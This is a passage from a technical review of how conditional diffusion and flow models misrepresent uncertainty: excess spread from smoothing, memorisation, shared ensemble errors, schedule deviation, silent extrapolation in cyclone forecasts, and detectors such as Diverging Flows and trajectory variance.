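To test whether smoothing causes the extra spread, Sharma and colleagues produced smoothing in three ways. They stopped a network's training early, penalised velocities that change quickly with the condition, and replaced the network with kernel ridge regression, a classical method for fitting smooth functions. In each case, less smoothing lowered the average variance. The networks in these tests received new data at every update, so their extra spread came from too little training or from the penalty, not from a shortage of data.

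Across four test functions and all methods and smoothing levels, the average excess variance and the average squared bias had a correlation of 0.85. Most settings lay near or above the line where the two are equal, as the theorem predicts. But stronger smoothing raises both averages, so this correlation is only weak evidence that the variance identifies the particular conditions where a model is wrong. A separate test on predicting rewards, described below, is more relevant because inputs with larger variance also tended to have larger errors.

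Other methods also produce too much spread. Sharma and colleagues compared a flow model with four standard methods: a network that predicts a Gaussian, the same network with dropout, an ensemble of five Gaussian networks, and a Bayesian neural network. They compared the methods at stages of training where each had an average squared bias between 0.45 and 0.50. All four alternatives had inflated spread centred on the smoothed mean, while the flow model put more of its samples near the top and bottom of the fast wave, where most of the true values lie. The flow model's intervals also contained the true values about as often as they should, while those of the other methods clearly did not.

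### Coverage until overfitting begins

Sharma and colleagues see this as a useful property. If a model cannot distinguish a condition from its neighbours, a mixture of the outputs for all of them is a sensible forecast, and the samples provide error bars without a separate calibration step. They tested this in three areas, with prediction sets meant to contain 75, 90 or 95 per cent of the true outputs.

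The first was policy evaluation, which predicts how much reward a robot's controller will collect after a given state and action. It used three simulated tasks with 200,000 examples each. The second was predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, immune signalling proteins or drugs, and the third was imitating human actions in the Push-T task. On held-out examples, the sets contained the true outputs at least about as often as intended until the training and validation losses diverged. Coverage on those examples then fell, although it stayed high on the training data.

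The sets were also smaller than those from the simplest form of conformal prediction, which adds the same margin to every prediction. A conformal correction changed the flow model's sets little.

These results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions. In the cell experiments, Sharma and colleagues split the cells at random, so the held-out cells had received the same treatments as the training cells. Cells given the same treatment also vary naturally, and a model can achieve good coverage by learning that variation. Coverage can also be good on average even when the sets are too wide for easy conditions and too narrow for hard ones.

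A user also has to decide when overfitting begins. Sharma and colleagues chose the point where the validation loss stopped improving by at least 0.01 per cent for cells, 2 per cent for policy evaluation and 5 per cent for Push-T. They offer no formal guarantee of coverage, and their theorem applies to an idealised smoothed model, not to every neural network.

Past that point the spread can become much too small. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies models trained on distinct conditions with one output each, so the training data never contain two answers to the same condition, even if the task is ambiguous. In its theory of networks with one trained layer, widening the network while keeping the data fixed makes the mean more accurate at new conditions. But the variance within each condition falls below the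 true value and vanishes in the limit.

Kim and Lee found the same pattern with a full-sized network that turns 8 × 8 thumbnails of faces into 32 × 32 pictures. Given a new thumbnail, the model generated new faces that fitted it but were nearly identical to one another. With 2 × 2 thumbnails, which contain much less information, the same kind of model generated varied faces.

*Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how misleading such samples can be. Its model generates simulated fields for requested cosmological parameters. The test estimates one parameter, the density of matter, from the generated fields and compares it with the requested value. When trained on only 64 fields, the model copied them. The estimates were almost unbiased, but their intervals were about 2.5 times narrower than for real fields. The 95 per cent intervals contained the requested value in only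 16 of 32 cases, compared with all 32 for real fields. With 1,024 training fields, the model no longer made copies, but the intervals still contained the requested value in only 19 cases.

If spread falls during training, the model may therefore be learning to distinguish between conditions, or it may be starting to memorise the training data. Coverage on held-out cases helps to tell these apart, because it should stay near the intended level if the model is learning to distinguish conditions and fall if it is memorising.

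### Why an ensemble may miss the problem

Suppose condition A has only one correct answer, but five flow models all generate +1 for it 75 per cent of the time and −1 otherwise. Their means are all 0.5, so the epistemic variance is zero and the aleatoric variance is 0.75. The mutual information is also zero. The correct aleatoric variance is zero, so the entire 0.75 comes from model error.

This can happen even when the members differ. If one model assigns a weight of 0.65 to A's own answer and the other assigns 0.85, the epistemic variance is 0.04 and the aleatoric variance is 0.71. About 95 per cent of the variance would still be classed as aleatoric under the formula. A hospital that relied on these numbers might order another scan when it should have collected more training data.

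Sharma and colleagues did not test whether ensembles of flow models fail in this way. The claim is an inference from their work, whose comparison uses an ensemble of Gaussian regression networks. A direct test would train several flow models on a curve with known noise, stop training early, and check whether the aleatoric estimate is too high while the epistemic estimate stays low.

HyperDM's sine-curve experiment comes close to testing whether smoothing inflates the spread of samples. Its aleatoric estimates were slightly too high at every noise level except the highest. Smoothing could explain this, but Chan and colleagues did not vary the amount of smoothing, so the cause is unclear.

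The clearest support comes from the regression experiment by Jiménez and colleagues described earlier, in which an ensemble's noise estimate included an error that its members shared. They trace the problem to regularisation, which favours simple functions during training and can cause a shared error even when the network can represent the true function. They advise users to treat an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty.

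*Can we trust our models?* (2026) disputes part of their argument. It agrees that the spread of a classifier with calibrated epistemic uncertainty cannot show bias, but argues that users can still trust such a model locally. The five flow models above would not meet the calibration requirement, since they show no epistemic uncertainty about a wrong answer.

Evidence from unconditional diffusion models suggests that ensemble members can share errors even when they are trained on different data. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained models on two separate sets of 30,000 faces and got similar pictures from the same starting noise. They also calculated how limited data affects linear denoisers. On average, it makes them behave as if the noise were stronger than it is, which pulls their output too far towards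 the dataset mean. Every member of an ensemble would tend to make this error. However, the error removes detail instead of adding spread, so it supports only the claim that models share errors.

Training models on different data can still expose some mistakes. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces and found that they diverged when removing small amounts of noise. Models trained on smaller sets diverged much more. The members of such an ensemble might therefore differ on fine details even if they share the same broad error.

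Agreement between flow models on ordinary conditions is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* reports that its three models agree on valid conditions and disagree on conditions far from the training data. Good training would make the models agree on valid conditions, but so would all three smoothing the conditions in the same way.

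### Schedule deviation

Smoothing across conditions can also make a model inconsistent with its own outputs. Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?*, measure this with a quantity they call schedule deviation. To compute it, they generate many outputs for one condition and add the scheduled amount of noise to them. This gives the intermediate states that an ideal denoising process with the same outputs would pass through. They then compare how the learned velocity and the ideal velocity would change the density of those states:

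SD(c, t) = ∫ |∂p_learned/∂t − ∂p_ideal/∂t| dx

Both densities are the same at time t, so the formula compares only how the two velocities would change them next. Summing the result over all noise levels gives the total schedule deviation for condition c. The calculation needs no training data because the reference is the model's own output distribution, not the true one.

Smoothing across conditions can make a model's denoising inconsistent. Suppose the true outputs are N(0,1) for one condition and N(0,4) for a neighbour, and the model averages the two velocities for a condition halfway between them. This average is correct for outputs with a variance of 2.5 at very high noise, but 1.6 at very low noise. No single output distribution fits both, so the model cannot be denoising consistently.

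Different samplers then produce different output distributions, even with infinitely many steps. In this example, the output variance is 2.0 with DDIM and about 1.85 with DDPM, so an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty based on the spread of samples would depend on the sampler. Under the weighted average that Sharma and colleagues describe, both samplers would give 2.5, the variance of an equal mixture of the two true distributions.

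Pfrommer and colleagues tested real networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and paths through a maze. For the images, the condition was a position on a two-dimensional map that places similar images close together. For the maze, the condition was the starting point, and some starting points allowed several good routes to the centre. Schedule deviation appeared in all three datasets and was higher for conditions where DDPM and DDIM outputs differed more.

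Schedule deviation persisted with more data and larger networks. On the digits, Pfrommer and colleagues varied the training set from 10,000 to 60,000 images and the network from about 13 to 37 million weights. Larger networks had slightly lower schedule deviation, but the gains diminished, and more data sometimes increased it. It also varied considerably between digits that were equally common in the training data.

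A test on photographs of celebrities was inconclusive. Schedule deviation had no clear relation to the difference between samplers, but Pfrommer and colleagues had to leave out one term of the calculation because it needed more memory than they had. Even on the small digit images, computing a map of the deviation took several hours, longer than training the model. There is little evidence yet about large image models.

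### Why more data may not remove it

Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the persistence to a bias toward smooth functions. In their first model, the training data contain only a few separate conditions. The network fits those perfectly and learns the smoothest possible velocity in between, which is a weighted sum of the velocities at the training conditions. With two conditions, the weights change linearly from one to the other. Pfrommer and colleagues call this self-guidance because classifier-free guidance also combines velocities in this way.

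This explains why more examples of the same conditions would not help. The network already fits those conditions perfectly, and the new examples contain no information about what lies between them. A larger network would not help either unless it interpolated differently between the conditions. In a small experiment with two training conditions, schedule deviation was almost zero at both but appeared between them.

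The explanation is less complete when the conditions fill a continuous range. More data should then fill the gaps, and a weaker preference for smoothness should make the averaging more local. Pfrommer and colleagues give a theorem for evenly spread conditions, but its proof treats the joint density of state and condition as constant across conditions. That is true only if every condition is equally likely to lead to the same noisy state, which would make the condition almost useless. Sharma and colleagues keep the weighting by this density in their analysis, and the weighting turns an average of velocities into a mixture of answers.

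Whether an error that remains with more data counts as epistemic depends on the definition. Many textbooks describe epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce. If the experiments on digits generalize, schedule deviation does not fit that description. It isn't aleatoric either, because it comes from the network rather than ambiguity in the task. Jiménez and colleagues use a broader definition that includes anything a better model or a different learning algorithm could reduce. Schedule deviation may fit that definition, since a different training method could make the velocities more consistent. The extra spread that Sharma and colleagues found fits both definitions, because it falls with more data and more training.

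Schedule deviation is probably better called a model error than a measure of uncertainty. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that it may be unrelated to whether the outputs match the true distribution. A user can look for it by running DDPM and DDIM with many steps and comparing the range of outputs, but close agreement does not mean the model has learned the answer. The model that gives +1 for condition A 75 per cent of the time has no schedule deviation, yet both samplers would produce the wrong answer in a quarter of their runs.

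## Whether a model signals that a condition is unfamiliar

A flow model that has only partly learned a familiar condition tends to generate outputs that vary too much. On a condition unlike anything in its training data, its outputs may instead vary too little. Because they also look plausible, the user can't tell from them that the condition is unfamiliar. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret call this silent extrapolation in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*.

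Their explanation starts from smoothness. A network is Lipschitz in its condition if changing the condition by some distance changes the output by at most K times that distance. Write u for the straight-line velocity that training uses as its target, v for the velocity the network predicts, and E(c) for the average of ‖v − u‖² under condition c. If no predicted velocity is longer than M, then for a valid condition c and an unfamiliar one c̃,

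|E(c̃) − E(c)| ≤ 2K(M + ‖u‖) · ‖c̃ − c‖

Training makes E small for valid conditions, so E must also be small for any condition very close to a valid one. The path from noise to output then looks as direct as it does for a valid condition. Networks tend to learn smooth functions, which keeps K small, so E stays small even somewhat farther from the valid conditions.

The argument doesn't cover distant conditions. Suppose K, M and the length of u are all 1. At a distance of 0.01 from a valid condition, E can rise by at most 0.04. At a distance of 1 the limit is 4, but the squared difference between two velocities of length 1 is never above 4 anyway, so the inequality rules out nothing. A distant condition may still go unnoticed, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

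### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Tsakonas and colleagues cite a real case from weather forecasting. The model is not a diffusion model, but the experiment is unusually well controlled. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet after removing every training sample with a sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and cut the data by a quarter. For comparison, they trained other networks on the full data and on a set of the same reduced size that kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each set, from different random starts.

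The test used 20 Category 5 storms, each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states. In these data, Category 5 storms have pressures below 970 hPa. Networks trained on strong storms forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The typical forecast from networks trained without strong storms barely went below 980 hPa. If a storm was already stronger than any in training when the forecast began, these networks forecast that it would weaken.

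Tsakonas and colleagues say that such forecasts predict mild conditions, which slightly overstates the error. Sun and colleagues describe a model forecasting a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no signal that the forecast is wrong. Standard accuracy scores for global weather did not reveal the problem either, because they were about the same whether or not the training data included strong storms.

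Training the five networks separately did not prevent the error. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 of their forecasts kept the storm's pressure above 980 hPa for five days, and the real pressure fell outside their range. The networks may have disagreed more than usual, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. A forecaster who treated the range as the set of possible outcomes would still have been badly misled.

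An event can also lack local precedent and still be forecast well. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the networks forecast intensification for every test storm in that basin, often to well below 970 hPa. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines the Dubai storm of April 2024, which brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to an area where the training data had never exceeded 33. Five days ahead, two of three AI models forecast more than 50 millimetres, and a rule that rejected everything without local precedent would have discarded both of these good forecasts. The training data contained similar storms in other regions that were at least as wet, and the analysis found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones.

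Recent models do better on cyclones in general. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested GenCast, a conditional diffusion model, on the storms of 2025. For 78 per cent of the 41 storms they could score, GenCast gave the observed positions higher probability than the leading physics-based ensemble did. Its peak winds were still too weak, and its forecast spread was still miscalibrated. GenCast had strong cyclones in its training data, so this isn't a test of silent extrapolation. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that a newer model, also trained on a dedicated cyclone database, forecasts intensity better than specialised regional models. Better data seem to have reduced the earlier weakness, so some of it was probably epistemic in the ordinary sense.

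### Training a flow to bend

If smoothness hides unfamiliar conditions, one reasonable answer is to train the model not to respond smoothly to them. Ordinary training requires correct velocities only for valid conditions, so a designer can make the model behave oddly on invalid ones with little effect on its normal work. By comparison, an ensemble depends on its members happening to disagree, and a separate detector requires training and running a second model.

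Tsakonas and colleagues call their version Diverging Flows. Each training step starts with a valid condition c and creates a negative condition c̃, which the model should learn to treat as invalid. By default, the method computes how the flow-matching error changes with each value in c, then moves every value slightly in the direction that increases the error. It repeats this a few times but keeps each value within a set radius of where it started. For temperature maps, the radius is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 5 degrees Celsius.

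Two penalties then push the velocity under c̃ away from the training target:

L_repel = max(0, ‖u − v(c)‖ − ‖u − v(c̃)‖ + m_r)

L_curve = max(0, d(u, v(c)) − d(u, v(c̃)) + m_c)

The distance d is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two velocities, so the first penalty concerns the size of the error and the second concerns its direction. The margins m_r and m_c set how large the gap must be. If the error under c is 0.2 and m_r is 1, the first penalty is zero once the error under c̃ reaches 1.2. This keeps the network from widening the gap indefinitely, which could worsen its predictions under nearby valid conditions. The total loss is the usual flow-matching loss plus a weighted sum of the penalties.

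After training, the model generates an output as usual and keeps the intermediate states. The score compares them with a straight line from the starting noise x_0 to the finished output x̂_1:

S = Σ_i mean |x_{t_i} − ((1 − t_i) x_0 + t_i x̂_1)|

The mean runs over all the values in a state, and the sum runs over the solver steps. A straight path at constant speed scores zero. Conformal prediction on valid conditions sets the threshold, typically so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of them.

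A theorem in the paper partly links the penalties to the score. If the mean squared difference between a path's velocity and the constant velocity between its endpoints is at least Δ, the path's mean squared acceleration is at least π²Δ. However, the penalties compare the velocity with the training target, not with that constant velocity. A network could output the same large, wrong velocity for every negative condition, which would usually satisfy both penalties in an image with many pixels. The path would still be perfectly straight and the score zero, so experiments are needed to show whether the paths bend.

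Ambiguity also affects the score. The ideal path is straight if a valid condition has exactly one output. If the outputs instead follow N(m, 1), the ideal path from x_0 ends at m + x_0, but at the halfway point it is about 0.29|x_0| away from the straight line. A detector with a single threshold may therefore reject more of the ambiguous conditions, even though it accepts 95 per cent overall.

### Results and running cost

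The simplest tests use a spiral in the plane, where valid conditions are points on the curve and invalid conditions are points off it. The model either predicts the next ten points or generates any point on the curve. The weather test uses the temperature-forecasting task of Chan and colleagues, with their artificial hot spots as invalid conditions. In the last task, the model turns handwritten digits into pictures of house numbers, and the invalid conditions are pictures of clothing or handwritten Japanese characters. The table gives the AUROC for separating invalid from valid conditions.

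| Method | Spiral, generation | Spiral, prediction | Hot spots | Clothing | Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow, likelihood | 0.493 | 0.566 | 0.512 | 0.529 | 0.516 |
| Ordinary flow, path score | 0.495 | 0.594 | 0.599 | 0.527 | 0.513 |
| Three-model ensemble | not tested | 0.688 | 0.863 | not tested | not tested |
| Diverging Flows | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.860 |

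In the second row, the path score is nearly useless without the special training. With that training, a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of ordinary temperature maps accepts only 1.6 per cent of maps with hot spots.

Accuracy on valid conditions hardly changes. The average squared error on the spiral rises from 0.0000843 to 0.0000848, and the FID for house numbers from 4.102 to 4.104. On the temperature maps, the PSNR falls from 36.97 to 36.36 decibels. The ensemble of three models forecasts better, at 37.73 decibels, but gives a weaker warning that a condition is unfamiliar. The path score adds about 0.8 per cent to the computation needed for generation. Training also takes more computation, because each negative condition requires extra gradient calculations, though on the spiral one search step worked almost as well as five.

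Results from DiffPath, the path-based image detector described earlier, weaken the case for training the generative model itself to signal unfamiliar conditions. DiffPath can check conditions if a separate diffusion model is trained on valid ones. Its better version scored 0.993 on the hot spots, 0.991 on clothing and 0.929 on Japanese characters, slightly above Diverging Flows on all three. The main advantage of Diverging Flows is that it needs no second model.

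### Beyond the negatives used in training

Tsakonas and colleagues tested whether the weather model can recognise unfamiliar conditions other than the negatives it trained on, which all lie close to valid conditions. They replaced the temperature maps with random noise and images of digits, clothing and Japanese characters. The AUROC was 1.000 in every case, so the signal clearly extends beyond the training radius. They argue that it has to, because training does nothing to straighten the paths again for distant conditions. But training does nothing to keep those paths bent either, so the test is stronger evidence than the argument. The test is also easy, because these inputs look nothing like temperature maps.

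Detection depends heavily on the choice of negatives. Shearing and distorting the valid digits gave better detection than the default search, with 0.987 on clothing and 0.892 on Japanese characters, but similar changes to temperature maps gave only 0.733 on hot spots. The objection seems to be right when the negatives are a fixed collection of handwritten characters, which gave 0.710 on clothing and 0.572 on Japanese characters.

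Detection also depends on the settings. In separate runs on the weather task, a radius of 0.8 lowered the AUROC to 0.640. (That radius allows changes of about 41 degrees on the paper's temperature scale, although the paper gives 83.) A repulsion margin m_r of 10 gave 0.668, compared with 0.949 for a margin of 200. These failures are visible only because the hot spots were available for testing, so a user who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar condition to expect can't check the settings this way.

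None of these tests uses a condition that looks natural but is rare, such as a cyclone stronger than any in training. They also don't include a valid but unusual condition that the model could have handled, like the weather before the Dubai storm, so we don't know how often Diverging Flows would reject a good forecast made from such a condition.

### When an ensemble disagrees

Ordinary training does not determine a model's output for an unfamiliar condition, so the members of an ensemble may disagree more on such conditions even without special training. The temperature map results support this, since the ensemble's AUROC of 0.863 is far better than a single ordinary model's.

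The same approach does poorly on the spiral. A threshold that accepts 95 per cent of valid conditions also accepts 89 per cent of invalid ones. Smoothness probably explains part of this. If two models are Lipschitz with constant K, the gap between their velocities can grow by at most 2K times the distance from a valid condition. The arms of the spiral are 0.4 apart, so a point between them is at most about 0.2 from a valid condition. An ensemble should do better on conditions further away, unless its members all extrapolate in the same direction, as the five FourCastNet networks seem to have done.

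The ensemble is also small, so its variance estimate is very noisy. The noise matters less for a temperature map, where the score combines 4,096 values, than for the spiral, where it combines 20. Tsakonas and colleagues did not test a larger ensemble, so 0.688 may understate how well disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar condition.

Smoothing, which mixes the answers for similar conditions, can produce both narrow outputs on unfamiliar conditions and the excess spread that Sharma and colleagues found on hard but familiar ones. The mixture is wide when those answers differ, as on a rapidly changing curve, and narrow when they agree, whatever the true answer is. Suppose a model treats a new condition as similar to three training conditions with answers 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and weights them equally. Its outputs have a variance of about 0.007, but if the true answer is 5, the squared error of their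 mean is 16.

The theorem on excess spread averages over the conditions that the model trained on, so a model may still produce a narrower spread for an unfamiliar condition than for a familiar one. This fits the cell images of Wu and colleagues, where low variance was the warning sign. Several models could agree on a wide mixture for a hard but familiar condition, yet each form a different narrow mixture for an unfamiliar one. Disagreement between models may therefore rise even as each model's spread falls.

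### New combinations of familiar attributes

Many scientific users want outputs for conditions that nobody has measured. *Shortest-Path Flow Matching with Mixture-Conditioned Bases for OOD Generalization to Unseen Conditions* (2026) describes such requests as routine. For example, a biologist may have images of one cell type under a treatment and of a second cell type without it, and want to know how the second would respond. A new combination of familiar parts like this is called compositional shift. A detector that rejected every unseen condition would make the model useless for these predictions.

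In *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift*, Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026) score the generated samples instead of refusing the condition. They first prove that if a combination is missing from the data, no score based on those data can certify that samples match the combination's true distribution, because the parts may interact. For example, a treatment might have one effect on every cell type in the training data and a different effect on the new one.

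It is still possible to check each attribute separately, but the training data must include a reference condition and, for every other value of every attribute, a version of the reference that differs only in that value. Otherwise, the attributes' effects can't be separated. For example, if every blond person in the data wore glasses, there would be no way to tell whether a feature was associated with blond hair or with glasses.

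The score compares features from an image encoder and has two parts. The realism part measures how far a sample's features lie from the average for real training images, allowing for how the features normally vary together. For each requested attribute, the faithfulness part takes the squared distance to the average features of images with the requested value and subtracts the squared distance to the nearest average for any other value. Suppose one feature averages 1 for smiling faces and −1 for the rest. A sample at 0.8 then gets 0.2² − 1.8² = −3.2 if the user asked for a smile, and +3.2 if the user asked for no smile. Demirel and colleagues rescale both parts using real images and add them to get what they call a trust score, although a higher value means less trust.

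They first tested it on faces with four attributes: male, smiling, blond and wearing glasses. Training included only faces with none of these or exactly one, which is 5 of the 16 combinations, but the model generated all 16. The second test used microscope images of four cell types under 1,138 genetic treatments, with 25 combinations held out. They accepted a sample if its score was below a threshold that would accept 95 per cent of real images. They measured quality with the kernel Inception distance (KID), which compares the features of generated and real images much as FID does, and subtracted the KID between two sets of real images from the result.

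| Images | Samples accepted | Excess KID, random samples | Excess KID, accepted samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 58.7% | 0.368 | 0.224 |
| Cells | 4.4% | 0.323 | 0.196 |

These figures are for the standard diffusion model, and two variants gave similar results. The accepted samples are about 39 per cent closer to real images on both datasets, but for cells this requires discarding more than 95 per cent of samples. A combination's average score also correlates with its difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for faces and 0.90 for cells.

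The score and the KID in the table both use features from the same encoder, so some of their agreement may be circular. Demirel and colleagues therefore repeated the cell test with CellProfiler, a program that directly measures properties such as cell shape and texture. On unseen combinations, selection reduced the samples' excess distance from real cells by 18 to 29 per cent, depending on the model. This gain is smaller than the one in the table, but it is stronger evidence that the score reflects biology.

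A small network that maps the denoiser's internal features to those of an encoder also makes it possible to reject a sample before it is finished. For faces, scoring samples after 83 of 250 steps lowered the excess KID by 33 per cent and avoided two-thirds of the denoising for rejected samples. After about 166 steps, filtering worked as well as it did on finished images.

The score helps choose among samples, but it can't detect an unexpected interaction. If a treatment kills only the new cell type, a realistic image of healthy treated cells could pass both checks and still be wrong. The theory also covers only attributes with discrete values, so it doesn't apply to a continuous dose.

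### Scoring an input together with its prediction

A detector that examines only the condition takes no account of how hard the task is. Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, avoid this by scoring the input and the prediction as a pair. They train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs x and correct answers y. For a new input, a separate prediction model supplies y_pred, and the diffusion model estimates the likelihood of the pair:

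log p(x, y_pred) = log p(x) + log p(y_pred | x)

The first term is low when the input is unusual, and the second is low when the prediction is implausible for that input. Suppose the correct answer follows N(x, 0.01), so it is usually within about 0.1 of x. At x = 0, predicting 1 instead of 0 lowers the second term by 50 but doesn't change a score based on the input alone.

The diffusion model computes the likelihood by running the sampler's ODE from the pair back to noise and adding up how much the flow expands or contracts along the way. The detector flags a pair if its log-likelihood is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a few training examples. The detector doesn't need correct answers for the new cases.

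In an experiment on fluid flow, the likelihood of the input and prediction together was clearly related to error, but the likelihood of the input alone was not. Of the several kinds of starting flow, the one with the highest input likelihood still led to large errors. Raonic and colleagues also computed other scores from the same input-prediction pairs, including one based on the shape of the diffusion path. The AUROC in the table measures how well each score separates large prediction errors from small ones, because the size of the error is closer to what a user cares about than whether the input is unfamiliar.

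| Task | Likelihood of the pair | Path shape of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.936 | 0.912 |
| Fluid flow, one training dataset | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fluid flow, mixed training data | 0.992 | 0.918 |
| Humidity forecasts | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.808 | 0.808 |

The likelihood is clearly better only on the mixed fluid data, so most of the benefit seems to come from scoring pairs. On the wave data, it also beat two methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty with dropout, and ran faster. The humidity model was trained on data from South America, and the detector flagged all the cases from Africa and Asia, where the forecasts were poor. The weakest result is on brain scans, where the test included a different type of MRI scan and slices taken from an unfamiliar direction.

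A low likelihood does not always mean that a case is unfamiliar. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, Raonic and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the trucks from the training data, and trucks then got low likelihoods. Cats did too, although they were as common as most other classes, but they were hard to classify. The likelihood can still be used to predict errors, but a user can't tell from it whether more data would help. An ambiguous condition also lowers the likelihood, because it spreads the probability over many answers.

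In these tests, the diffusion model scores another network's predictions. The same method could score a conditional diffusion model's samples, but that would require a second diffusion model of the pairs, and the paper includes no such test.

The cyclone experiment suggests a case that the method would miss. In half of the tests, Sun and colleagues started the forecast a day before the storm became stronger than any in the reduced training data. The storm was still weak and of a familiar kind, and the networks predicted that it would develop moderately, in a familiar way. Both the input and the prediction would probably look likely, even though the real storm reached Category 5.

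## Unfamiliar inputs, invalid outputs and task failures

The cyclone forecasts failed even though they started from ordinary weather. Such failures are easier to count in robot experiments, because each run either completes its task or doesn't. Römer and colleagues trained SmolVLA, a model that generates arm movements from camera images and a written command, on simulated household tasks. It succeeded in 79 per cent of runs in familiar scenes, 64 per cent with the objects rearranged and 60 per cent with new lighting, but only 34 per cent with the camera moved. In Push-T, the block-pushing task, a small policy trained on 50 demonstrations succeeded in only 20 per cent of runs, even though the test scenes come from the same distribution as the demonstrations.

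A detector for unfamiliar scenes would therefore give false alarms in most runs with rearranged objects, and it would have little to detect in Push-T. In both cases, the failed movements are usually still possible. Invalid outputs are a separate problem, and they are easiest to study in unconditional models, which have no conditioning input that could be unfamiliar.

### How a smooth denoiser fills gaps in the data

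Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, found that diffusion models sometimes generate samples in the empty space between neighbouring groups of real data. They call this mode interpolation. Their simplest dataset has 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow Gaussians with means 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The midpoint between neighbouring means is ten standard deviations from each, so real data practically never fall there. Some of the 100 million samples they drew from a trained model did fall in these gaps. Fewer did when the researchers used more training data, moved the groups further apart or took more sampling steps. On a grid of 25 Gaussians, the stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

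They argue that this happens because the ideal denoiser's estimate has to change sharply between answers. In the earlier example with two answers, −1 and +1, the estimate is tanh(α_t x_t/β_t²). Its slope at the midpoint is about 100 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 10,000 when the standard deviation is 0.01. Neural networks tend to learn smoother functions than this. If a network's slope cannot exceed 100, a state at 0.005 in the last step gives an estimate of about 0.5 instead of the ideal denoiser's 1, and no later step corrects the error. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact score of their Gaussian data, no samples fell in the gaps.

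In images, the groups are separate in the network's internal features, not in the pixels. In one dataset, a triangle, a square and a pentagon each have their own column and each appear in half the images. About 5 per cent of the model's images repeated a shape, for example by showing two squares. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands generated some hands with six to eight fingers. Mode interpolation is a plausible explanation for the extra fingers, but it is harder to confirm because nobody knows the true groups.

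Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the explanation by smoothing the score on purpose. Penalising large weights and shrinking the training set both made the learned score smoother, and both put more samples in the gaps. They also prove a lower bound on the model's density at a distance δ from the edge of a group:

p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

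C is the lowest density on the edge, S limits the size of the score, and L limits how fast the score changes. In the data with three Gaussians, the distance from a point six standard deviations from one mean to the midpoint between two means is 0.2. Over that distance, the density of the first Gaussian falls by a factor of e³², or about 80 trillion. If the network learns a score only a quarter as steep, the density falls by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000.

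On photographs of hands, the error in the score accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in invalid outputs, so other causes probably matter too. Bhosale and colleagues also propose a training penalty on scores that change too slowly, weighted most heavily on the last steps. It reduced invalid outputs by up to about a quarter.

A network needs some smoothing, because the unsmoothed score for a finite training set only reproduces the training images. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) argues that smoothing the score, unlike smoothing the density, can keep new samples on the surface where the data lie. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that some interpolations are useful, for example when a user wants a combination of attributes that is missing from the training data. The smoothing that adds a sixth finger probably also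 helps a model generate normal hands that it was not trained on.

The sampler also matters. Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* that DDIM can get stuck near the midpoint between two groups even with the exact score. The midpoint repels nearby states, but a state very close to it may not move away before generation ends. This can happen to only a tiny share of starting points, since exact DDIM and exact DDPM produce the same distribution. The result probably matters mainly when a network's errors put extra states near the midpoint, where DDPM's fresh noise can push them out.

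With one trained model of the 25 Gaussians, DDIM produced more samples between the groups than DDPM did, and taking more DDIM steps did not eliminate the difference. Adding a few DDPM steps at the end of a DDIM run reduced the number of these samples.

### The trajectory-variance detector

The denoiser is steepest in a gap, so a small change to a state there changes the predicted clean output a lot. Aithal and colleagues used this to build a detector that records the predicted clean output at each step in a chosen window, such as the last 15 steps, and computes the variance of those predictions. A high variance suggests an invalid output.

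On the shapes, a threshold removed 95 per cent of the invalid images and kept 95 per cent of the valid ones. If 500 of 10,000 images were invalid, the threshold would remove 475 of them and 475 valid ones, lowering the invalid share from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Results on the Gaussians were similar. On about 130 hand images that the researchers labelled themselves, the detector removed 80 per cent of the faulty hands and kept 81 per cent of the good ones. *When to Lock Attention* (2026) later used the same measure for video diffusion.

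*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan et al., 2026) tested the detector more widely. The detector still separated good hands from faulty ones, but on four other datasets it did little better than guessing, even with the window tuned for each dataset.

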